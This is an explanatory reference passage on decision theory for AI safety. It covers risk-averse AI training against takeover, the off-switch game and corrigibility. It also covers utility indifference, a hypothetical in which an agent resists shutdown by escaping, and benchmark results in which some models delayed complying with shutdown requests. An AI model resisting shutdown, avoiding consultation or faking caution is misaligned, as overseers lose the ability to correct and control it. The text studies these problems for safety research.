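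A successor that only stores the plan avoids this difficulty, because "Heads, Abigail; tails, Benjamin" is a complete instruction. But a stored plan covers only what the agent foresaw. A third kind of successor follows Machina's rule for counting risks already borne. It remembers the fixed prize and its probability, and uses the original preferences to judge any new offer. The table compares successors in the Allais tree when an unexpected offer arrives at the choice point.

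| Successor | Foreseen choice | $5 million for sure | 98% chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | gamble | accepts | accepts |
| Expected utility, original utilities | gamble | accepts | accepts |
| Expected utility, fitted utilities | million | indifferent | refuses |
| Stored plan | million | no instruction | no instruction |
| Machina's rule | million | accepts | accepts |

At the outset, the agent would have wanted its successor to accept both offers, because they would have raised the value of its plan from 1 to 1.012 and 1.007. Only an agent following Machina's rule makes the foreseen choice correctly and accepts both. The agent therefore has a reason to ensure that its successor carries out its plan, but this need not lead to expected utility. The fitted maximiser is attractive mainly when memory is scarce and surprises are rare.

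### When an agent wants to change itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues study self-modification in agents that do maximise expected utility. In their model, every action also selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing the future.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Behaviour it predicts | Result |
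|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future one | that of its current or future policy | makes itself easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | its current one | that of its current policy | is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | its current one | that of its future policy | makes only harmless changes |

They illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because it values winning now and its later self would stop trying to win.

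The proof for realistic agents works forward one step at a time. If a proposed successor would act badly after some possible observation, choosing it lowers the agent's expected utility now, so an optimal agent will not choose it. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

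The argument does not apply to agents that violate independence. It assumes that the agent's present policy will still be the best one later, judged by its present standards. The unchanged Allais agent fails that condition because its later self takes a gamble that the agent now rejects, so if it is realistic, it will want to change. A naive agent is more like the ignorant one, since it mispredicts its later choices and sees nothing to fix.

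Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems would protect their goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. The Allais agent has to choose between getting the odds it wants now and keeping its rule for comparing odds, because it can get those odds only by changing the rule its later self will use.

Even for expected-utility maximisers, the guarantee covers only situations that can arise under the agent's actual course of action, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. "Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original utility function. So, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a system whose designers meant it to keep learning its goals may rewrite itself to stop learning.

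The online post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* questions whether capable minds must end up as expected-utility maximisers. It suggests an economy as a possible exception, since economies can last and grow more capable while violating the independence axiom. Suppose a farmer with $110 and a merchant with $100 bid over what their town will build. The farmer wins and gets a canal. If a flood is also possible, the farmer spends $20 preparing for it, leaving $90, so in a dry year the merchant wins and gets a market. The town's choice in dry years then depends on something that happens only in wet ones, which violates independence.

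The post treats this only as a possible example, because its author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves or invaders, or of how an expected-utility maximiser could stop parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals. In the comments, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect many kinds of preference to be stable: an agent considering a change to itself judges the plan by its current preferences, and a plan to stop caring about something usually scores badly. The Allais agent is an exception, since its current preferences favour the change.

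### Training an AI to be cautious about money

A designer might therefore look for a kind of caution that the system has no reason to rewrite. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which underlies the entropic risk measure.

Forethought proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last, and then paying them to cooperate. The aim is to protect people from AI systems that acquire goals their developers did not intend and might try to seize control. If such a system valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, and thought it had a 50% chance of seizing control, it would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

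In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w).

The AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − exp(−0.01x), which never exceeds 1. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, so it is worth at most 0.5, however much the AI would gain. The AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, so cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). This passes 0.5 when x is about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough.

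Forethought prefers CARA to rank-dependent utility mainly because CARA satisfies the independence axiom. A CARA agent is an expected-utility maximiser, so the usual money pumps do not work on it and it does not need to bind its later self.

A CARA agent is also easier to train. It makes the same choice whatever independent risks it already faces, so trainers can reward the right choice without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is or what else it expects to earn. By contrast, an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars prefers a sure $35 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but if it is also waiting for an unrelated coin toss to win or lose it $1,000, it prefers the gamble.

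Forethought also mentions as an advantage that CARA utility has an upper limit. The limit distinguishes CARA from some other forms of expected utility, but it isn't a reason to reject rank-dependent utility, which works equally well with a utility function that has one.

Because its utility has an upper limit, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought admits that this looks unwise, but argues that CARA is *reflectively stable*: a sophisticated AI would not reason its way out of it, because CARA has none of the usual defects. This argument removes one motive for change, but it does not favour CARA over other utility functions. An AI whose utility was proportional to its money would satisfy the same axioms and have as little reason to become cautious. Stability would therefore preserve whatever attitude to risk training produced, even if that attitude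 was wrong.

An AI might also want money only as a means to something else, such as making paperclips. Forethought conjectures that training such an AI to be cautious about money would make it cautious about paperclips too, because an AI that was irrational or misjudged what money could buy would do badly elsewhere in training. But if it later discovered a much cheaper way to make paperclips in bulk, its attitude to money could change while its goal stayed the same.

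### A hundred bets, or a hundred copies

Repetition gives an agent another reason to abandon caution. Risks tend to even out over many independent bets, so one that refuses a single favourable bet may want to accept a hundred. Knowing this, it might start to act as though it were risk-neutral.

Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars can choose between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. It values one gamble at $25, so it refuses it. For a package of seven such choices, it still prefers the sure money, by $280 to $277. For eight choices, it prefers the gambles, by $321 to $320, and for a hundred, it values the gambles at about $4,718 and the sure money at $4,000. If it takes the hundred choices one at a time, ignoring the others, it will refuse every gamble, so it would pay up to about $718 to bind itself to accept them all.

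The CARA agent in Forethought's example values one gamble at about $38. Paul Samuelson's work of 1963 explains why repetition does not change its choice. For independent gambles X and Y,

E[exp(−α(X + Y))] = E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αY)],

where α is the degree of risk aversion, 0.01 in the example. The sure sums that the agent would accept in place of the two gambles therefore add up. A hundred gambles are worth about $3,799 to it, still less than $4,000.

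Not every expected-utility maximiser passes this test. Under constant *relative* risk aversion, an agent's caution depends on how large a gamble is compared with its wealth. One such agent, with logarithmic utility and $50, would refuse one gamble but accept the package of a hundred. It would not be changing its mind, since it would make a different plan as soon as it learned how many bets were coming. But for a designer counting on the AI's caution, the effect would be much the same as if it had changed its mind.

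In the argument from many copies, many copies of the same AI each face the choice once, instead of one AI facing it repeatedly. If a hundred copies with r(p) = p² care about their combined winnings, they would all prefer to gamble. They might agree to do so, or each might gamble because it expects the others to reason as it does. Forethought points out that this does not tempt CARA agents, for the same reason as before.

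The protection depends on the gambles being independent. Suppose two CARA copies can bet on opposite sides of the same coin. Each would take a sure $40 over its own gamble. But if they care about their combined winnings, both should gamble, because together they would get a sure $100 instead of a sure $80. Copies that could hedge for one another might therefore take risks that none would take alone.

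### What CARA would not prevent

No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help make their successors safe. One critic objected that cautious AIs might wait until they were strong enough to rebel. Forethought replied that developers could use the time to buy evidence of misalignment and work on safety.

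Making an AI too risk-averse can lead it to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If α, its degree of risk aversion, is 0.01, it cooperates, because cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. If α is 0.1, it steals, because stealing now has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating has 0.51. Developers have more leeway to set α too low. At one millionth, the payment needed for cooperation rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable system.

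CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. At α = 0.01, an AI would turn down a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a loss equivalent to $2,000. It might therefore refuse instructions that carry a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought advises against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints, and thinks CARA fits better with following instructions within rules.

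The hardest practical question is whether an AI that learns caution on small bets would stay cautious when the stakes are enormous. Trainers can reward its choices between prizes of less than $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but they cannot safely test it with the world as the prize. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models' caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

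Critics doubt that training would make an AI cautious if its other goals had gone badly wrong, since it could fake caution just as it could fake obedience. Proponents admit that they aren't confident either, but they argue that caution is simple and quick to learn, so an AI may acquire it before it can fake anything, and that even a rough approximation of it would help. They want it as a backup in case attempts to give the AI good goals fail.

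Another critic would prefer AIs that take risks, because a failed takeover attempt would be a more convincing warning than a confession obtained with a small payment. The authors replied that such an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, so people would have to accept that risk to get the warning. The critic still thought the evidence from deals would be much weaker, but agreed that cautious AIs were probably the better choice.

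A third critic pointed out that the developer might at some point stop paying the AI or take away what it has, whether through malice, error or a change of politics. Even if this is unlikely on any given day, the risk adds up, and might eventually exceed the one-time risk of trying to escape. The paper's answer is that the AI cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day, and an escape attempt would put those earnings at risk immediately. This answer is stronger if the AI can spend its wages as they arrive, because the developer could seize any savings for as long as the arrangement lasted.

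## The assistant that would rather not ask

An agent that cannot bind or rewrite its later self may have an easier way to keep its plan, which is to avoid information that would change its mind. This matters for an AI assistant that is supposed to check with a person before it acts, because the person's answer may be such information.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to avoid free information. Janina Hosiasson and David Blackwell, among others, had proved similar results earlier.

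Suppose an agent has to choose one of several options and can first hear a message. It knows which messages are possible, exactly one of them will be true, and it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Hearing the message costs nothing and changes neither the options nor the agent's utilities. Let f be the option it would choose without the message. Then

EU(f) = Σ P(m) × EU(f given m) ≤ Σ P(m) × (highest EU of any option given m),

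where P(m) is the probability of message m and the sums cover every possible message. The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of listening first. The equality holds because the expected utility of f is the average of its expected utilities after each message. The inequality holds because the agent can always stay with f. If some possible message would make another option better than f, listening is strictly better.

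The theorem is about averages, so true information can still do harm in a particular case. A commuter who learns that the trains are running may leave the car at home and then find every train full. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance of being helped always makes up for the risk of such harm.

### Paying not to know

The agent with r(p) = p² can break this rule in Allais's first choice. Suppose that before it chooses between the certain million and the gamble, it can find out for free whether its ticket is numbered 1 to 11. If it doesn't ask, it takes the million, which is worth 1. If it asks and the answer is yes, it will gamble, as it does in Raiffa's tree. If the answer is no, it gets the million whichever option it takes. Asking therefore gives it the same odds as the gamble, which is worth 0.9901. A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.0099 in utility to avoid finding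 out, the same amount it would give up for a contract that removed the gamble.

Wakker (1988) proved in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of independence leads to a refusal of this kind in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers gamble B to gamble A, but prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. It has to choose one of the mixtures, and it can first learn whether the chance event that leads to C has occurred. If it learns that the event has not occurred, it will choose B, so learning first gives it the mixture it likes less. It therefore declines the information. An agent that never declines free information must obey independence, provided that its preferences are continuous and rank all gambles without cycles.

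One objection was that this argument implicitly relies on dynamic consistency. Wakker replied that it requires only that the agent foresees its later choice and cannot bind itself. The result therefore applies to sophisticated agents. A naive agent accepts the information because it expects to keep its plan. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that a resolute agent also has no reason to refuse it, though they call this way of saving the value of evidence somewhat trivial.

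The refusal also depends on a single chance event deciding both mixtures. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, considers a version in which a separate die roll decides each mixture. An agent that learned both results could pick whichever mixture had turned out well, so it might want to know them even though it violates independence.

Wakker offered his result as an argument for independence, because he thought a good theory of choice should never imply that anyone ought to turn down free information. People have ordinary reasons to turn down information, such as fear of bad news or a wish to avoid responsibility, but he would not count such information as free. In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey asked about someone who declines a test for a gene that would kill them at about 40, although the result would not change what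 they could do. Wakker answered that this person's utilities seem to change with the result, and that his argument excludes such cases.

Kelsey also noticed that an expected-utility maximiser gives the information in Wakker's example no value, because it would make the same choice without it. In the Allais case, a maximiser with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 gambles whether or not it knows its ticket's range. This agent, which satisfies independence, would not pay to hear the message, whereas the agent that violates independence would pay to avoid hearing it.

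### Evidence that misleads

Lara Buchak explains the refusal in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). Evidence can mislead an agent by giving it good reason to choose something that turns out worse than what it would have chosen without the evidence. If the agent holds ticket 1 and learns that its number is between 1 and 11, it gambles and gets nothing instead of $1 million. If it holds one of tickets 2 to 11, it gambles on the same news and gets an extra $4 million. An expected-utility maximiser always finds the possible gains from evidence at least as important as the risk of being misled. An agent that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes may find the risk more important, and Buchak concludes that declining the evidence can then be the best way to pursue its goals.

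Buchak's explanation describes the risk correctly, but hearing the news about the ticket would not by itself harm the agent, which could listen and still take the million. The agent refuses to listen because it expects its later self to gamble on terms it now rejects, so Buchak's explanation still leaves the agent in conflict with itself.

An agent might have good practical reasons to avoid evidence and still fall short as an inquirer, whose aim is to have accurate beliefs. But Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's attitude to risk is rational, an agent that applies it to accuracy will sometimes do well as an inquirer by not looking. This is because evidence can make a belief less accurate as well as more accurate, so gathering it is a gamble with accuracy. They leave open whether we should accept this conclusion or give up the attitude to risk.

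Ambiguity-averse agents can refuse information for a similar reason. The sophisticated bettor at Ellsberg's urn would pay up to $33 not to learn whether the ball was yellow. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible rules proposed for them. They add that much depends on how we think such agents should make sequential decisions.

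Hill replies that the usual argument miscalculates what the information is worth. As before, he holds that agreeing to receive a hint can immediately change an agent's beliefs. He compares this to insurance, where the chance that a house will be damaged may depend on whether its owner is insured, so a buyer should judge each policy by the chance of damage under that policy. Likewise, the bettor should judge each option, accepting or declining the hint, by the beliefs she would have after choosing it.

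Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent that judges by worst cases never prefers to refuse information, whatever bets are on offer, if and only if accepting it adds no probabilities to those the agent takes seriously. Suppose the bettor expects to learn whether the ball is red, and the organiser offers to tell her whether it is yellow. If she will learn both, she has no reason to refuse. If the new hint replaces the old one, she may refuse, but Hill says the new hint is not free in that case, because she gives up other information for it.

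Hill's figures for a drug investor, applied to the urn, show what happens in the second case. When yellow loses, a bet on red placed immediately is worth 1/3. If the bettor accepts the replacement hint, the chance of red could be anything from 2/15 to 4/5, and the prospect of betting after the hint is worth only 2/15. But she would have placed the immediate bet before learning whether the ball was red, so the information she gave up could not have helped her win it. Instead, she loses her confidence that a third of the balls are red. Hill's calculation is consistent, but it relies on the same change of belief that was hard to accept for the urn.

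### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, proposes to remedy this by making the machine aim at whatever a person wants while leaving it unsure what that is.

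In their game, a robot is considering an action that would give a person utility U, which may be negative. The robot does not know U, but it aims to maximise the person's utility. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Russell illustrates the game with an assistant called Rob, who is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

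The general theorem assumes that the person allows the action exactly when U is not negative. The robot never does worse in expectation by asking, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. If Rob thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

The robot values its off switch because it treats the person's use of the switch as information, so the person's answer must depend on U, the value of the action. Suppose instead that lightning might switch the robot off, and would leave it on with probability p whatever the value of U. Waiting would then be worth p times the expected value of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

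People also make mistakes, and *The Off-Switch Game* considers a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. To describe the balance more generally, suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the chance that the person allows an action of value U. Waiting is better than acting when

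σ² × E[π′(U)] > μ × (probability that the person says stop).

The left side is large if the robot is uncertain and the person becomes noticeably more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if the person stopped it at random. When the robot is confident, the left side is small, so the person has to be reliable.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model several ways people fall short of perfect rationality. They also find that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

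### Two reasons not to defer

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem needs stronger assumptions than a designer can safely make. The machine has to maximise expected utility and be certain both that it will update by Bayes' rule and that it will learn what the person really prefers.

His first reason for doubt is that the machine may not value learning without the first two assumptions. Designers might want an assistant to share people's caution about risk and ambiguity, but such an assistant sometimes avoids information. A referee suggested simply not building such assistants. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees it as a real drawback, since many people are cautious about risk and ambiguity and might want an assistant to act with the same caution.

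An expected-utility maximiser can also have a reason to refuse information if it thinks it might update incorrectly. Exact updating can require more computation than any realistic machine could manage, and a capable machine would know that it might malfunction. Neth points out that any chance of such a failure makes it right to refuse free information in some situation.

His second reason is that even a machine that values learning may not trust Alice's answer, because it might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

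He grants that nothing in current AI systems obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. He argues that the guarantee can fail even if we describe machines in these terms.

### If the person never errs

The first reason matters in the original game only if something else goes wrong. The table gives the result of each choice when the person allows every good action and stops every bad one.

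| Robot's choice | Action is good (U > 0) | Action is bad (U < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

A rule respects dominance if it never prefers one option to another that does at least as well whatever happens. Waiting does at least as well as each alternative in every case, so any such rule will choose waiting or be indifferent. Risk-weighted utility and judging options by their worst expected values both respect dominance.

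If Rob weights probabilities with r(p) = p², for example, he values booking the first hotel at −6.67 and asking at 7.2. On his own he would not book, so he gains by asking, as the expected-utility maximiser does. He gains just as much if Alice only gives her opinion and leaves the decision to him, because he learns from her answer whether booking would be worse than doing nothing.

Buchak's account explains why Rob's case differs from the Allais case. News that the ticket is between 1 and 11 can mislead the agent, but Alice's answer can't mislead Rob because it tells him which of his two options is better. If her answer takes effect automatically, doubts about updating don't matter either, because Rob has nothing left to decide.

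The recursive agent can be an exception, since it may value the same odds differently when it learns the result in stages. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies recursive agents that prefer to learn everything at once, and cites experiments in which people were more averse to risks that resolved gradually. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 25% chance of being worth 0, and a 25% chance of being worth −0.01. If the agent waits, the person stops the action only in the last case. A recursive agent with r(p) = p/(2 − p) values acting immediately at 0.329 but waiting at only 0.300, because waiting splits the risk into two steps. It would therefore rather act and risk the small loss. With r(p) = p², splitting the risk makes no difference, and the recursive agent waits.

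### If the person sometimes errs

Neth's second reason alone defeats the guarantee, even for an expected-utility maximiser. In the second hotel case, booking without asking has a higher expected utility than asking and obeying if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. At 2%, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because an assistant that defers both learns Alice's answer and gives up the option of booking if she objects. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, he would lose nothing by listening, but at an error rate of 2% he would book regardless of her answer.

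Neth does not give figures for a risk-averse assistant, so this example was invented for this reference. The assistant can take an action that is good with probability 0.9, with a utility of 1, and otherwise bad, with a utility of −0.5. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. The overseer says "stop" whenever the action is bad and, by mistake, in 10% of the cases where it is good.

The overseer therefore says "stop" 19% of the time (0.10 + 0.09). After "stop", the chance that the action is good is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%. If the overseer says "go", the action is certainly good. With r(p) = p², the values are:

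- act without listening: −0.5 + 0.9² × 1.5 = 0.715
- listen, then choose afresh: 0.81² × 1 = 0.656
- act after hearing "stop": −0.5 + (0.09/0.19)² × 1.5 = −0.163

The agent's best plan is to act whatever the overseer says, but if it hears "stop", it will prefer to do nothing.

| Agent | Attitude to listening | What it does if it hears "stop" | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | indifferent | acts | 0.85 |
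| Naive | indifferent | stops | 0.656, though it expects 0.715 |
| Sophisticated | pays up to 0.059 not to listen | would stop, so it acts without listening | 0.715 |
| Resolute | indifferent | acts | 0.715 |
| Recursive | pays up to 0.059 not to listen | would stop, so it acts without listening | 0.715 |

The expected-utility maximiser values acting after "stop" at 0.21, so it acts whatever the answer is, and the message has no value to it. The sophisticated agent would be willing to listen if it could commit to ignoring the answer. The recursive agent would not listen even then, because it values listening and then acting regardless at only 0.600.

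Only the naive agent lets the overseer stop it. Departing from expected utility makes that agent more obedient in this case, but an overseer could hardly rely on its obedience, which depends on the agent failing to foresee its own behaviour. The sophisticated agent and the expected-utility maximiser both act against the overseer's judgement, but one listens first and the other never asks. If the agent has listened, the overseer at least knows about the disagreement and may be able to step in.

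It also matters whether the overseer's answer takes effect automatically. If it does, even the naive agent avoids asking, because it has no later choice to mispredict and so correctly values asking at 0.656. The expected-utility maximiser avoids asking too, since obeying is worth 0.81 to it and acting is worth 0.85. Neth similarly says in a footnote that misleading signals explain a refusal to defer when the answer takes effect automatically, while a dislike of information explains it when the machine chooses for itself.

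### How reliable the overseer has to be

Suppose the overseer still catches every bad action, but the share of good actions it stops by mistake can vary. If this share is below about 6%, the sophisticated agent with r(p) = p² wants to ask and will obey. Between about 6% and 15%, it would obey if it asked, so it avoids asking. Above 15%, it would act even after "stop", so the answer makes no difference. An expected-utility maximiser asks and obeys below 5.6% and ignores the answer above that. It never strictly prefers not to ask, as Good's theorem implies.

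An agent that avoids asking may want to ask if it becomes more cautious. This happens at the earlier 10% error rate when the agent weights probabilities by r(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more caution. Up to a k of about 1.5, the agent listens but ignores "stop". From there to about 6.6, it avoids listening. Above 6.6, it gives bad results so much weight that it wants to ask and will obey. A designer who made an assistant slightly more cautious so that it would consult people more could therefore make it consult them less.

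These thresholds depend on the agent's belief that 90% of such actions are good. If only half are good, acting every time gives people an average of 0.25, while obeying the overseer gives them 0.45. But the agent will still act without permission if it keeps its mistaken belief. Neth sees this as a problem because the game was supposed to protect people when a designer fails to specify the right goal. If the overseer can err, the designer has to specify the right starting beliefs instead, which may be just as hard.

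His example of what could go wrong is a machine confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. It has some doubt about whether people would tell it their real preferences, so it goes ahead without asking. Even if machines almost always deferred, a single exception like this could be irreversible.

A rational, honest overseer can also give the wrong answer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine and the person have the same goal, but each may have information that the other lacks. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off, because the person would be deciding with too little information. Better communication never lowers their shared payoff, but a limited exchange of messages can make the machine defer less often.

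## The agent that has agreed to shut down

An overseer can press an off button to stop a machine without waiting for it to ask permission. But a capable machine might disable the button, copy itself to another computer or talk the overseer out of pressing it. Developers could ask the machine beforehand whether it will comply, but the earlier cases show that an agent can sincerely plan one thing and later do another.

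*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, a machine that did nothing would pass. Nate Soares and co-authors set out the problem in 2015 as part of a broader aim they called *corrigibility*. A corrigible machine also doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

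### Compensating the agent

An early proposal was to make shutdown cost the agent nothing. Stuart Armstrong called this *utility indifference* in 2010, and Soares and his co-authors examined it in 2015. The agent has its ordinary goal until someone presses the button and the goal of shutting down afterwards. The designer then adds a correction to the utility it gets after a press:

correction = (expected utility if nobody presses) − (expected utility of shutting down after a press).

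Suppose the agent expects 10 from its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and shutting down is worth 0. The correction adds 10 to the value of shutting down, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed and has no reason to use any resources to block the button or press it.

The agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, because the compensation always matches what it would have got without a press. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that the agent therefore has no incentive to keep the button working, and that it will make long-term investments even if it will almost certainly shut down before they pay off.

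Soares and his co-authors found another problem, which they called managing the news. Suppose the task is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, so the agent expects 5. It could arrange for someone to press the button and shut it down whenever the task turns out to be worth 0. The task would then be worth 10 whenever nobody pressed it, so the correction would rise to 10. The agent's total would rise from 5 to 10, although it had done nothing to improve the task.

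### The Allais tree as a shutdown plan

This illustration, made for this reference, turns the Allais tree into a shutdown plan. An agent is working on a task worth 1 to it, and there is an 11% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. If they do, the agent can comply, and compensation makes complying worth 1 as well. But the shutdown procedure briefly opens a connection through which the agent could escape. If it resists by trying to escape, it has a 10/11 chance of succeeding, which is worth 2, and otherwise it gets 0.

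The numbers are the same as those in the tree with a fixed prize of $1 million, so each agent behaves as it did there. Every agent except the expected-utility maximiser uses r(p) = p².

| Agent | Plan before the press | Value at the outset | After the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | resist | 1.09 | resists |
| Naive | comply | 0.9901, though it expects 1 | resists |
| Sophisticated | wants to comply but expects to resist | 0.9901 | resists, unless it has bound itself |
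| Resolute | comply | 1 | complies |
| Recursive | resist | 1.008 | resists |

More compensation would make the expected-utility maximiser comply only if it raised the value of complying to at least 1.82. The agent would still rather have the operators press the button than finish its task, so it would have a reason to provoke them into pressing it.

### Asking in advance

Suppose the operators ask each agent beforehand whether it will shut down, and each answers honestly. The expected-utility maximiser and the recursive agent say no. The sophisticated agent says that it would like to comply but won't unless the operators bind it. This answer is helpful because the operators learn what to fix. The naive agent and the resolute agent both say yes.

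Even a perfect lie detector could not distinguish the naive agent from the resolute one, because both are sincere when they agree to shut down. Before the press, they have the same preferences and the same plan. They differ only in whether they follow the plan once it becomes unattractive, and the naive agent wrongly expects that it will. An honest promise is therefore good evidence of what an agent wants now, but much weaker evidence of what it will do.

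The answer also depends on how likely the agent thinks a press is. If the probability is q, the agent with r(p) = p² values the plan to resist at

(1 − q/11)² + (10q/11)².

This is more than 1 when q is above about 22%. The agent will promise to comply if the operators ask while shutdown seems unlikely, but will say it plans to resist if they ask when it thinks the chance of a press is one in four. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities gives the same answer at any q above zero. Operators could therefore ask about several probabilities, and treat a promise as unreliable if it changes with the probability.

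*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown more directly, by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work and observing how seven current models responded. It used 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine.

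The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on software bug fixes, 3.6% of tests based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any set, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

On the bug-fixing tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. In 14.4% of these failures, the model's stated reason was that it had nearly finished. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, and the replayed benchmark sessions did not carry out the model's commands.

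Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23.0%. Some suspicion of shutdown requests is useful, however. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and data, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one.

These tests do not record what a model planned, so a tester looking for naive agents would also need a version in which the model commits to a plan at the start of the session.

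### When agents interfere with the button

Thornley proved three theorems about which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what follows when nobody presses, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem requires six conditions:

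- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to judge its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
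- **Transitivity:** if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and otherwise Y, to a lower chance of X, and otherwise Y.

Backward Induction requires foresight but allows the agent to take the past into account. In Thornley's framework, the agent's preferences cover whole histories, so a resolute agent can satisfy Backward Induction if it correctly predicts that it will keep its plan.

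The agent with r(p) = p² violates Better Chances, even though Better Chances is weaker than the independence axiom, so the First Theorem doesn't cover this agent. After the press, the agent prefers resisting to complying, but at the outset it prefers a sure 1 to an 11% chance of the gamble on resisting and otherwise 1.

This doesn't make the agent safe. Suppose it gets a payoff of 2 for certain if it keeps running and 1 for certain if it shuts down. It values a 50% chance that the shutdown button is pressed at 1.25 and a 10% chance at 1.81, so it will try to prevent the press. Any agent that prefers a higher chance of the better of two sure payoffs will do the same.

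The other two theorems don't involve attitudes to risk. The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent cares about when it shuts down. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. In that case, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

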